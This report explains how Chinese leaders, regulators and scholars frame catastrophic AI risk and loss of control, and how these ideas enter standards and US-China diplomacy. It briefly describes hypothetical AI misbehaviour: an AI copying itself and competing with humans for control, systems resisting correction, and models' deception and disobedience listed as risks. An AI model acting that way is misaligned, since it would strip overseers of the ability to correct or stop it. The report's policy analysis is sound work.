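# How Chinese officials and experts discuss catastrophic AI risk, and how the discussion enters national standards

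## What do "safety" and "loss of control" mean in Chinese documents, and who writes them?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, possibly threatening human survival. Researchers worry mainly about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon. Western scientists argued about these dangers for years while outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists or officials shared the concern. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found signs of it among China's leading computer scientists from about 2020 and in top policy circles by 2024. In September 2024, a state standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding list of risks and countermeasures. The risks include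 AI escaping human control. New editions followed in 2025 and 2026.

This discussion is hard to follow from outside China because the central terms each have several meanings, and because the same phrases appear in speeches, regulations, technical standards and think-tank papers, only some of which are binding.

### Anquan

Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Zhao Xingyu (2026), in *Not All anquan Is the Same*, explains the difference using a rule of thumb from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby that safety is about what a system may do to its environment, while security is about what the environment may do to the system. For example, a self-driving car's perception software can cause a crash with no fault and no attacker because it copes badly with some conditions, which is a safety risk. An intruder could also break in and alter the software, which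 is a security risk. Chinese engineers call either one an *anquan* risk.

Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, thinks this ambiguity does practical damage. Suppose a carmaker argues that it has a safeguard for every hazard it identified, but an attacker could install a software update that changes what the car perceives. Reviewers who read only of an "*anquan* problem" may recheck the list of hazards and never ask who might attack the car, or how. Zhao proposes using a different word, *anbao* (安保), for security in new papers and engineering documents. The proposal doesn't change the names of laws and standards, so official texts would stay ambiguous even if every academic adopted it.

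*Anquan* also has a political sense. Hellström points out in *Security*, a dictionary entry on Party vocabulary, that Chinese has a single term for national security and state security. That term covers protecting the Communist Party's own rule, so "AI *anquan*" can include what a chatbot tells users about Taiwan. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), thinks Western readers overlook this. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which some American analysts took as agreement about catastrophic risk. Colville replied that ten of the 17 had also contributed to a standard whose list of *anquan* risks begins with violations of "core socialist values".

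The political reading does not fit every text. In July 2024, the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The call appears in a passage on public safety, near food, drugs and biosecurity, while AI-generated content is dealt with elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public here, not censorship. The surrounding words are usually the best guide to the meaning. Where they leave it unclear, Sheehan writes "safety/security".

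### Controllable

Chinese leaders have long said that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". In Sheehan's reading, *kekong* (可控), the word for controllable, for years mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference that it may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. A model could be controllable in all of these senses and still fail to shut down when instructed.

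The longer phrase "always under human control" is closer to the idea of controlling a machine. An expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology called for this in 2021, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the wording in 2023. But Arcesati points to a July 2026 essay in the Party's top theory journal in which human control seems to include preserving human judgment and power in general, a much broader concern than a runaway system.

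### Loss of control

The Chinese term for "loss of control" is *shikong* (失控). Chinese writers still had no settled definition of it for AI in December 2025, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. Li Qiang, who wrote the entry, is a specialist in military law, not the Chinese premier of the same name. The glossary came out of an unofficial dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) explains that the two sides proposed 20 terms at a session in Munich in February 2025 and each defined nine of them.

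Li defines "loss of control" by starting from "control", which in ordinary Chinese means mastering a thing and keeping it within bounds. Control requires being able to assess the thing accurately and correct the process as it runs. People lose control when the thing stops following set rules or human wishes, or when they can no longer operate and manage it. Li then cites a passage from the Framework's second edition in which an AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Li concludes that an AI system is out of control when it does not run according to the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

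The "or" makes this very broad. A customer-service bot that misreads its task would qualify, even if staff could easily switch it off. Li also classifies the Framework's warning about knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as *shikong*. In that case, terrorists learn from a model and existing weapons controls fail, but the model does exactly what its user asks. English-speaking researchers would normally call that misuse. So "loss of control" in a Chinese text may mean that a machine rebels, that it malfunctions, or that the state fails to contain dangerous knowledge.

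To distinguish degrees of control, Li borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps to organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the act in question. Li suggests putting an AI system in the group's place. A company that builds an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using tools) and plans its work would then have overall control, but perhaps not effective control over a step that the agent took unprompted. The distinction is useful for assigning blame, but less so for an engineer, who needs to know whether anyone can still stop the system.

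### Who does what

The Party leadership sets direction through General Secretary Xi Jinping, the Politburo, and the plenary meetings (plenums) of the Central Committee. In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, counts the plenums' decisions among the most authoritative signs of what leaders think. These decisions tend to be short on detail. The legislature, the National People's Congress, passes laws, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations.

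The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, is the most important body for AI from day to day. It is both a state regulator and a Party office. The Washington think tank CSIS notes that "Cyberspace Administration" is the public name of the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The CAC has led work on most of the binding rules on AI, starting with those on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. These first two sets of rules required providers to assess the *anquan* of their algorithms. According to Sheehan, the purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights.

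The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology and telecoms industries and writes standards for them. In March 2026, according to a headline in National Business Daily (2026), it sought comments on 121 planned industry standards, including one on the safe use of the Model Context Protocol, an interface that connects AI models to outside tools.

Most of the standards discussed here come from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260. It dates from 2002 and formally belongs to the national standards administration, according to UNIDIR's *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260)*, which uses the committee's older name. Companies, universities and state institutes all take part. More than 900 Chinese participants came to its standards week in Kunming in September 2025, according to SESEC, a European project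 that follows Chinese standardization. The CAC is also closely involved, and in practice TC260 works out what the CAC's policies mean for engineers. A CAC deputy director addressed the TC260 plenary in March 2026, according to SESEC (2026). TC260 wrote the third edition of the Framework under CAC guidance, and the only two contributors that Xinhua (2026) names in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* are the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre.

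CNCERT/CC and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) also appear often. CNCERT/CC, the national internet emergency centre, coordinates the response to cyber incidents and runs the CAC's website. CAICT is a research institute under MIIT. Its papers, such as the *AI Risk Governance Report* (2024), give companies a method for identifying, assessing and responding to risks, but have no legal force. Sheehan observes that university scholars fill many government advisory bodies and have more say in Chinese policy than technology executives do.

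### Which documents bind

The table ranks the documents by legal force, from the strongest to the weakest.

| Document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, below laws | Rules on protecting critical information infrastructure (2021) |
| Departmental regulation | CAC or a ministry, often several together | Binding, below both | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) |
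| Mandatory standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorizes | Compulsory | Labels on AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards administration | Voluntary | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | None | Quick technical advice, often ahead of a standard |
| Framework | TC260 | None | AI Safety Governance Framework |
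| Expert report | Think tanks, universities | None | CAICT and CISS papers |

China has no general AI law. *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations* (Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi, 2026), a law firm's guide, describes departmental regulations and lesser documents that rest on three broader laws covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The legislature added a clause on AI when it revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but the clause created no new legal requirement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. China Media Project called the first edition of the Framework a roadmap, "or even a wishlist".

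The Standardization Law (2017) distinguishes mandatory standards (GB) from recommended ones (GB/T). Companies must follow the mandatory standards, while the state "encourages" them to adopt the recommended ones. No one may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that falls short of a mandatory standard, and violators face civil liability, a mark on their credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. But Chen and Liu (2024) argue in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* that a mandatory standard is not itself law and gets its force from the laws behind it. This is why the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Measures on Mandatory National Standards* (2020) require each standard to have a designated enforcement department and a legal basis for punishing violations.

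Mandatory standards are rare in this field. In *The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws*, Xi Rui and Liu Jingwei (2026) searched the national database and found 568 national standards on network or information security, of which five were mandatory. One of the five concerns AI, and it covers the labeling of AI-generated content. They also found that the Cybersecurity Law requires network services to meet the relevant mandatory standards, although none have been written for network services. If Chinese officials want to turn a worry about loss of control into a technical requirement, a recommended standard is the most readily available instrument.

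### How a recommended standard gains force

A regulation can cite a GB/T standard. Xi Rui and Liu give the example of 2007 rules on protecting information systems, which require operators to build their systems with reference to several named GB/T standards. Operators under those rules can hardly treat the standards as optional. But such citations become outdated. The 2007 rules still cite the 2006 editions of two standards, which the standards administration replaced in 2019.

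A company can also bind itself to recommended standards. Under the Standardization Law, it must disclose which standards it follows, including recommended ones, and it is liable under civil law if its product does not meet them.

The strongest regulatory tool for AI is registration (备案, *bei'an*). Before offering the public a generative AI service capable of swaying opinion or mobilizing people, a company must assess the service's *anquan* and file the results through its local cyberspace office. The CAC then decides whether to register the service. Apps that only call a registered model go through a lighter local listing (登记, *dengji*). According to the CAC's notice on registered generative AI services (2026), 1,245 services had been registered and 955 apps listed by the end of October 2026. Each must show users which registered model it runs on and the model's number.

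TC260 writes the criteria for the assessment. Ng reported in 2024 that companies' self-assessments largely followed a TC260 technical document from February of that year. TC260 has since turned the document into a recommended national standard, in effect since November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company cannot legally launch its service until the CAC is satisfied, so a developer who ignored the CAC's own criteria would take a large commercial risk for no obvious gain.

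The registration requirement applies only to services for the public, so a laboratory that keeps a powerful model for its own use has nothing to register. For public services, the requirement is flexible. Ng pointed out that if regulators became worried about AI helping with biological weapons, they could plausibly ask developers to add a test for it to the same self-assessment.

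## What have China's leaders and diplomats said about extreme AI risk, at home and abroad?

Whether Chinese regulators ever add such a test depends partly on which risks Party leaders tell them to worry about. Leaders' statements about AI have grown more specific since 2017, but for most of that time the strongest language came from diplomats speaking abroad. Xi Jinping's first known public warning about AI "loss of control" came only in July 2026.

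### 2017 to 2024

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan is mostly about research and industry, and aims to make China the world's leading centre for AI by 2030. The dangers it lists are changes to employment, challenges to law and ethics, invasions of privacy and strains on international relations. The State Council wanted precautions to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", but described no scenario in which people lose control of it.

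*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, starts from the plan and collects statements by Chinese officials and experts. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has a reason to select encouraging quotations and leave out discouraging ones, though it gives a date and a source for each one it includes.

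In July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world had to stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He asked for systems of risk warning and response, a guarantee against "autonomous machine killing", and the ability for people to "press the stop button at critical moments". The last request is close to what engineers mean by control. Because Zhang spoke for the government, the Foreign Ministry presumably accepted the wording, but the speech required nothing of regulators at home. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further in a briefing to the council that month and spoke of human extinction.

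In October 2023, Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Besides the line about human control, the Initiative calls on countries to use AI technology to prevent AI risks. It also calls on them to discuss an international institution to govern AI "within the United Nations framework", where developing countries have more votes than the United States and its allies. Chinese officials have repeated both ideas ever since.

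China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The signatories, including the United States, warned of "serious, even catastrophic" harm from the most capable models and of unintended problems in controlling them. The warning was much more explicit than anything Chinese leaders had said in their own words. But China sent only a vice minister to the summit, and the declaration created no obligations.

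The July 2024 plenum's call for a system to oversee AI *anquan* carried more weight at home. That December, a national security research centre concluded in an essay that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years". The centre is part of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the essay covers misuse in weapons, cyberattacks and the danger of China falling behind, but does not explicitly address loss of control.

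In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a rare case of two heads of state agreeing on a specific, catastrophic use of AI to avoid. The agreement is narrow and leaves both militaries free to use AI to interpret radar data or suggest options to a commander. Sun Chenghao of CISS, the Tsinghua University centre behind the glossaries discussed earlier, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. In Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun proposes that the two governments bring in Britain, France and Russia, and work out more detailed red lines.

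### 2025

Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a threat that is large, probable and ignored, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and the Party's top official for science and technology. He also compared safety to the brakes on a car, saying that a driver who doubts them cannot accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI notes that senior officials have seldom called a specific risk a gray rhino, and that when they did so in finance, government action tended to follow.

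Ding's rhino referred to competition between countries, so the speech was not a statement about runaway AI. Beijing blames much of that competition on American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. The warning was therefore also a complaint about US policy, and Ding added that AI must not become a "game for the rich". He may have meant both the warning and the complaint sincerely.

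Three weeks later China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, to the AI Action Summit in Paris as Xi's special representative. He was much more senior than China's delegate at Bletchley, though the Paris summit dealt much less with extreme risk. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks used the occasion to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they describe as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An official of the state planning agency confirmed in July that the association had government support.

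At home, leaders treated AI as one more hazard for the state to manage. On 25 February 2025, the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing a version from 2005. It lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. On 28 February, the Politburo held a study session, where members discuss a theme and Xi gives instructions, on "constructing a safer China". Xi placed AI under public security, together with natural disasters, workplace accidents, and food and drug safety, and wanted officials to prevent harm in all of these areas. These two statements are among the leadership's least noticed abroad on AI, but they probably matter more to a Chinese official than a speech in Davos does, because they put AI into a system of monitoring and response that already has staff and procedures.

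The Politburo devoted a study session to AI in April 2025. According to the official summary, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he called for laws, ethical rules and systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the members. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) reports that Zheng warned in a July speech that AI in charge of its own training could exceed what humans can predict or control. He had not spoken publicly on the subject before. State media published only a summary of Xi's remarks from the April session, so it is not known whether Zheng gave the Politburo the same warning.

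Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked leader, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He acknowledged that AI's risks were attracting wide attention and said that humanity should always control the technology. He urged countries to agree on a global governance framework "as soon as possible". The organizers did not publish the full speech, and the official summary is close to what Li said at the same event a year earlier.

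The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Xinhua's text of the plan, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by calling AI an "international public good". Several proposals would help against severe risks. Countries would share information about threats, prepare emergency responses, invest in research on making models interpretable, and build shared testing platforms so that one country could accept another's safety tests. The plan also proposes safety guidelines for open-source developers. MIRI attributes the plan to the Foreign Ministry, which posted it on its website. But the conference issued it, not the central government directly, as Concordia AI points out, and no Chinese agency publicly took responsibility for carrying it out.

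### Xi on loss of control, 2026

Xi first warned about loss of control at a closed Politburo study session on future technologies in January 2026, where he was speaking about technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In July he spoke specifically about AI, giving its safety more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference. A few days later, on 17 July, he spoke at the World AI Conference, his first in-person appearance there. A full public speech was unusual because outsiders had learned most of his earlier thinking on AI from summaries of Politburo sessions.

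The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), has four main points: open innovation, security, respect for different civilizations, and global governance. On security, Xi told his audience to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI was advancing "at a staggering speed".

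Much of this was old. The monitoring, warning and response systems come almost word for word from the April 2025 session, and "under human control" had been in official texts for five years. That phrase is therefore too old to be good evidence that the concern had reached China's highest-level messaging, although Reuters presents it as a sign of this in a report published by The Straits Times as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The new element was *shikong* (loss of control), which Arcesati believes Xi had never before applied specifically to AI in any statement known to outsiders.

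Xi used it once and didn't explain it. In the same speech he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Beijing usually describes American chip controls. He also promised that China would keep AI galloping like a "fine steed", with both speed and stability. Three years earlier, Zhang Jun had also used the image of a horse at the Security Council, but as a warning.

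The ambiguity of *anquan* also affects translations of the speech. Early on, Xi asked how people could guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English translation uses "security", while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a machine translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety". The official version also turns a question about what happens "when machines begin to think" into one about getting along with "thinking machines", which sounds less like a warning. Foreign readers who rely on a single translation can easily get a stronger or weaker impression than Xi's Chinese audience did.

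### Did Xi mean misalignment?

AI safety researchers worry most about misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and may resist correction. The specialists DigiChina asked about the speech did not agree that Xi had misalignment in mind.

Arcesati thinks Xi's *shikong* probably refers to AI systems going wrong in some general way. She finds no clear sign, in the speech or in other policy signals, that China's leaders share the research community's worry about alignment. The Party theory journal's broad idea of human control, published the day before the speech, makes her more cautious. She does see one hint to the contrary in Xi's distinction between "inherent" (内生) and "secondary" (衍生) risks, which suggests some concern with flaws in the design of models as well as with how people use them.

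The hint is hard to interpret, because both Chinese words are also labels in TC260's Framework. The Framework uses "inherent" for flaws in the technology and 衍生, usually translated as "derivative", for wider effects on society. The edition in force in July 2026 listed AI's escape from human control among the derivative risks. Xi's speechwriters may simply have borrowed the Framework's terms. If so, his mention of inherent risks is weak evidence that he meant misalignment, but it does show ideas moving up from a standards committee to the top leader, rather than down as one would expect.

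The most natural reading of the speech is that Xi was worried about powerful AI systems behaving in ways people cannot manage, which would include misalignment but is broader. Some of the wider meanings of *shikong* (loss of control) fit the speech badly. The CISS glossary includes the spread of dangerous weapons knowledge under loss of control, but Xi listed abuse and malicious use separately from keeping AI under human control. He also linked loss of control to the speed of AI's progress, which would be odd if he meant censorship or dependence on foreign suppliers.

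Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, pays more attention to where the passage comes in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end, or mention it in a brief list of governance topics. This time it was the second of four points. In Lu's account, Chinese decision makers saw little urgency in making the underlying models safe while these lagged behind American ones, and thought that rules on applications were enough. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, Beijing has more reason to show that it shares foreign concerns, especially in countries where it hopes to sell. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic", and notes that China still requires little of the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which applications run.

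Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, thinks the speech will probably lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can release. She also noticed that Xi reaffirmed China's support for open source, despite its safety concerns. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech speeds up technical safety research or only tightens state control of the industry. In September 2026, TC260 published the third edition of the Framework, which lists deception and disobedience among the risks of models. TC260 had presumably begun drafting it well before July, so the speech may have confirmed its direction without causing it.

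### The dispute over American AI

China's next prominent warning came from State Security Minister Chen Yixin, whose ministry runs the country's intelligence and counterintelligence work. On 13 September 2026, he wrote in a government outlet that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as The Straits Times reports, and called for AI security to be strengthened comprehensively. He was describing what a hostile user could do with a capable hacking tool. In the terms used earlier, this is a security risk rather than a safety risk, because the model could do the damage without escaping anyone's control.

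This kind of warning may still be more persuasive in domestic policy, because officials can understand a foreign cyberweapon without taking a position on whether machines will ever develop their own goals. The remedies (patching, monitoring and testing) also overlap with those for other severe risks. Chen's argument could equally support faster Chinese development, since China would want its own models if it feared American ones.

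The same weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down for safety reasons. He wrote that controlling the pace of AI globally would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, in part by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. China's Foreign Ministry replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper with a nationalist tone, called the proposals "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

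The newspaper's complaint was mainly about containment, so it doesn't prove that Beijing dismisses the danger. Few governments would welcome a safety plan that included holding back their own industry, and Xi had objected to the same thing in July while asking for measures against loss of control. The ministry's word "fearmongering" is harder to explain this way. Chinese diplomats had themselves raised fears of runaway AI at the Security Council, but were evidently less receptive to them from an American company that advocated export controls. The day after the ministry's reply, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation and that China and the United States should build up their dialogue on AI.

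Other Chinese diplomats kept to less dramatic subjects. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to be cautious about military AI, so as to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

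China's largest institutional proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new international body that Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. State media gave few details beyond a tentative headquarters in Shanghai and three goals: deeper cooperation on innovation, a narrower gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance. AI Safety in China reported that Xi and a vice minister of foreign affairs promoted the plan again at international meetings that autumn. At the July 2026 conference, Xi announced that WAICO "has come into being in Shanghai".

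It started with 29 countries and no major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* in *Fortune* (Roytburg, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reports partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, which would match if *Fortune* counted China itself. Pakistan is a founding member. According to a Straits Times headline, in September Singapore was considering an invitation to join a "China-led AI bloc", presumably this one.

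So far the organization seems to focus more on access to AI than on extreme risk. When it was founded, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres on AI applications with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not offer joint safety testing or a system for reporting incidents, although the 2025 Action Plan had proposed work of this kind. Other documents from the conference have a similar focus. The state planning agency released a plan for AI development cooperation, and the CAC released an initiative on governing AI agents that includes a section on "respecting diverse governance models".

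Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks critics in Washington who dismiss such language overlook the countries it is aimed at. Most countries have no frontier AI company and fear being excluded from the technology more than the technology itself. Still, she doesn't find China's promises of equal treatment very credible. She doubts, for example, that Beijing would welcome Taiwan's effort to build a language model on Taiwanese data and traditional characters. Schaefer sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI products. She finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology organizations, but wants to see a broader range of members before she believes in it.

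The organization's members may even make some safety measures harder to agree on. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's representative warned that measures taken "in the name of safety" must not become a means of denying countries technology. The warning was aimed at American chip controls, but the same objection would apply to limits on releasing powerful models openly. But if China chose, an organization that includes dozens of countries without AI laws could quickly spread testing methods and emergency procedures.

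### Talks with the United States

Most severe AI risks involve the United States and China more than anyone else, because the leading developers are in those two countries, but Beijing took some time to agree to discuss them. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant from the Biden administration recalls that China's first response was "essentially a cold shoulder". The Chinese side was unhappy about export controls and saw little point in safety talks during a heated competition. By this account, it changed its approach after realizing that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking.

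The American and Chinese governments held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that the meeting made no meaningful progress because each side had expected a different conversation. Concordia AI, however, credits it with leading to the nuclear agreement that November. Both judgments could be right, since diplomats can prepare a short joint statement without technical experts who understand one another. After that, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for about two years.

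#### The Beijing summit

Xi raised the subject again with President Donald Trump on the sidelines of the APEC summit, the annual meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, in autumn 2025, saying he saw "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the *People's Daily*, the Party's official newspaper, named AI safety and climate change as challenges that the two countries shared. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", echoing Ding's image at Davos.

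Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but named no agenda or risks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and thought that talks might begin within four to eight weeks. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists AI among the critical issues that got only "a light touch" at the summit.

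Chinese policy scholars had modest hopes too. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended narrow topics where both countries face the same danger, such as methods for evaluating models, joint exercises on AI incidents, and shared terminology. Xiao also worried that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said exchanges must be mutual and China would not accept a place in "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". These scholars don't speak for the government, but Cai's condition fits what officials say about export controls, and it would rule out many proposals in which American institutes test Chinese models.

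The talks did not begin within eight weeks. Before the next summit, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in *how trump and xi can do ai safety* that details were still scant. Kimmel recalls earlier efforts that turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated disputes. Meanwhile, commentators in Chinese state media claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

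#### The Washington summit

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026 to prepare for Xi's state visit. China's Commerce Ministry later described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

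A trade channel has experienced negotiators and regular meetings, which the Geneva talks lacked. But it also puts AI incidents in the same negotiations as tariffs and chips, and looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Either government could be tempted to withhold safety cooperation to win concessions.

On the morning of 24 September, before the leaders met, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and to keep its development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. Roytburg thought it echoed speakers at the previous day's Security Council meeting. The phrase was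 more likely Xi's standard formula. It therefore doesn't signal a new policy, but it hardly supports Trump's claim that Beijing also wanted no rules.

The governments announced their results over the next two days. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Another exchange would take place in November, or by November in the American text. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed on the term. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

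An incident channel is modest but could be valuable. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into computer systems in the other, a quick message might prevent the confusion that Xiao Qian worried about by persuading the victim that it was not an attack. The channel would not make such accidents less likely. The published sentences also do not define an incident or set a deadline for governments to report one. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition makes it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together".

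#### Shenzhen, November 2026

The third summit of the year took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC leaders' meeting. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the summit would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Such an exchange would be close to the technical discussion the Americans had wanted in Geneva.

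Accounts differ on what the leaders agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a deal on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and adds that Trump spoke of a shared interest in superintelligence without defining it. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails, or the session of the AI dialogue that both governments had announced for November. In the readout, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The "minimum guardrails" deal is best treated as unconfirmed, because a financial news site is a weak source for an agreement of this importance and the Chinese government had good reason to publicize a real one.

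Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts count those restrictions among the main threats to the friendlier mood.

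Xi, too, adjusted his message to the audience. In the *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026) to the APEC leaders that day, he described AI as an engine of growth and encouraged its broad application. The passage did not mention losing control of AI, a subject he raised with Trump instead.

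## What do Chinese experts fear, and where do they disagree?

Chinese leaders have said little about how AI might escape human control or how likely they think it is. China's scientists and policy scholars discuss both in more detail, and they disagree. In July 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Dong, who works at CISS, recalls in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe "nodded gravely", but thinks they only appeared to agree.

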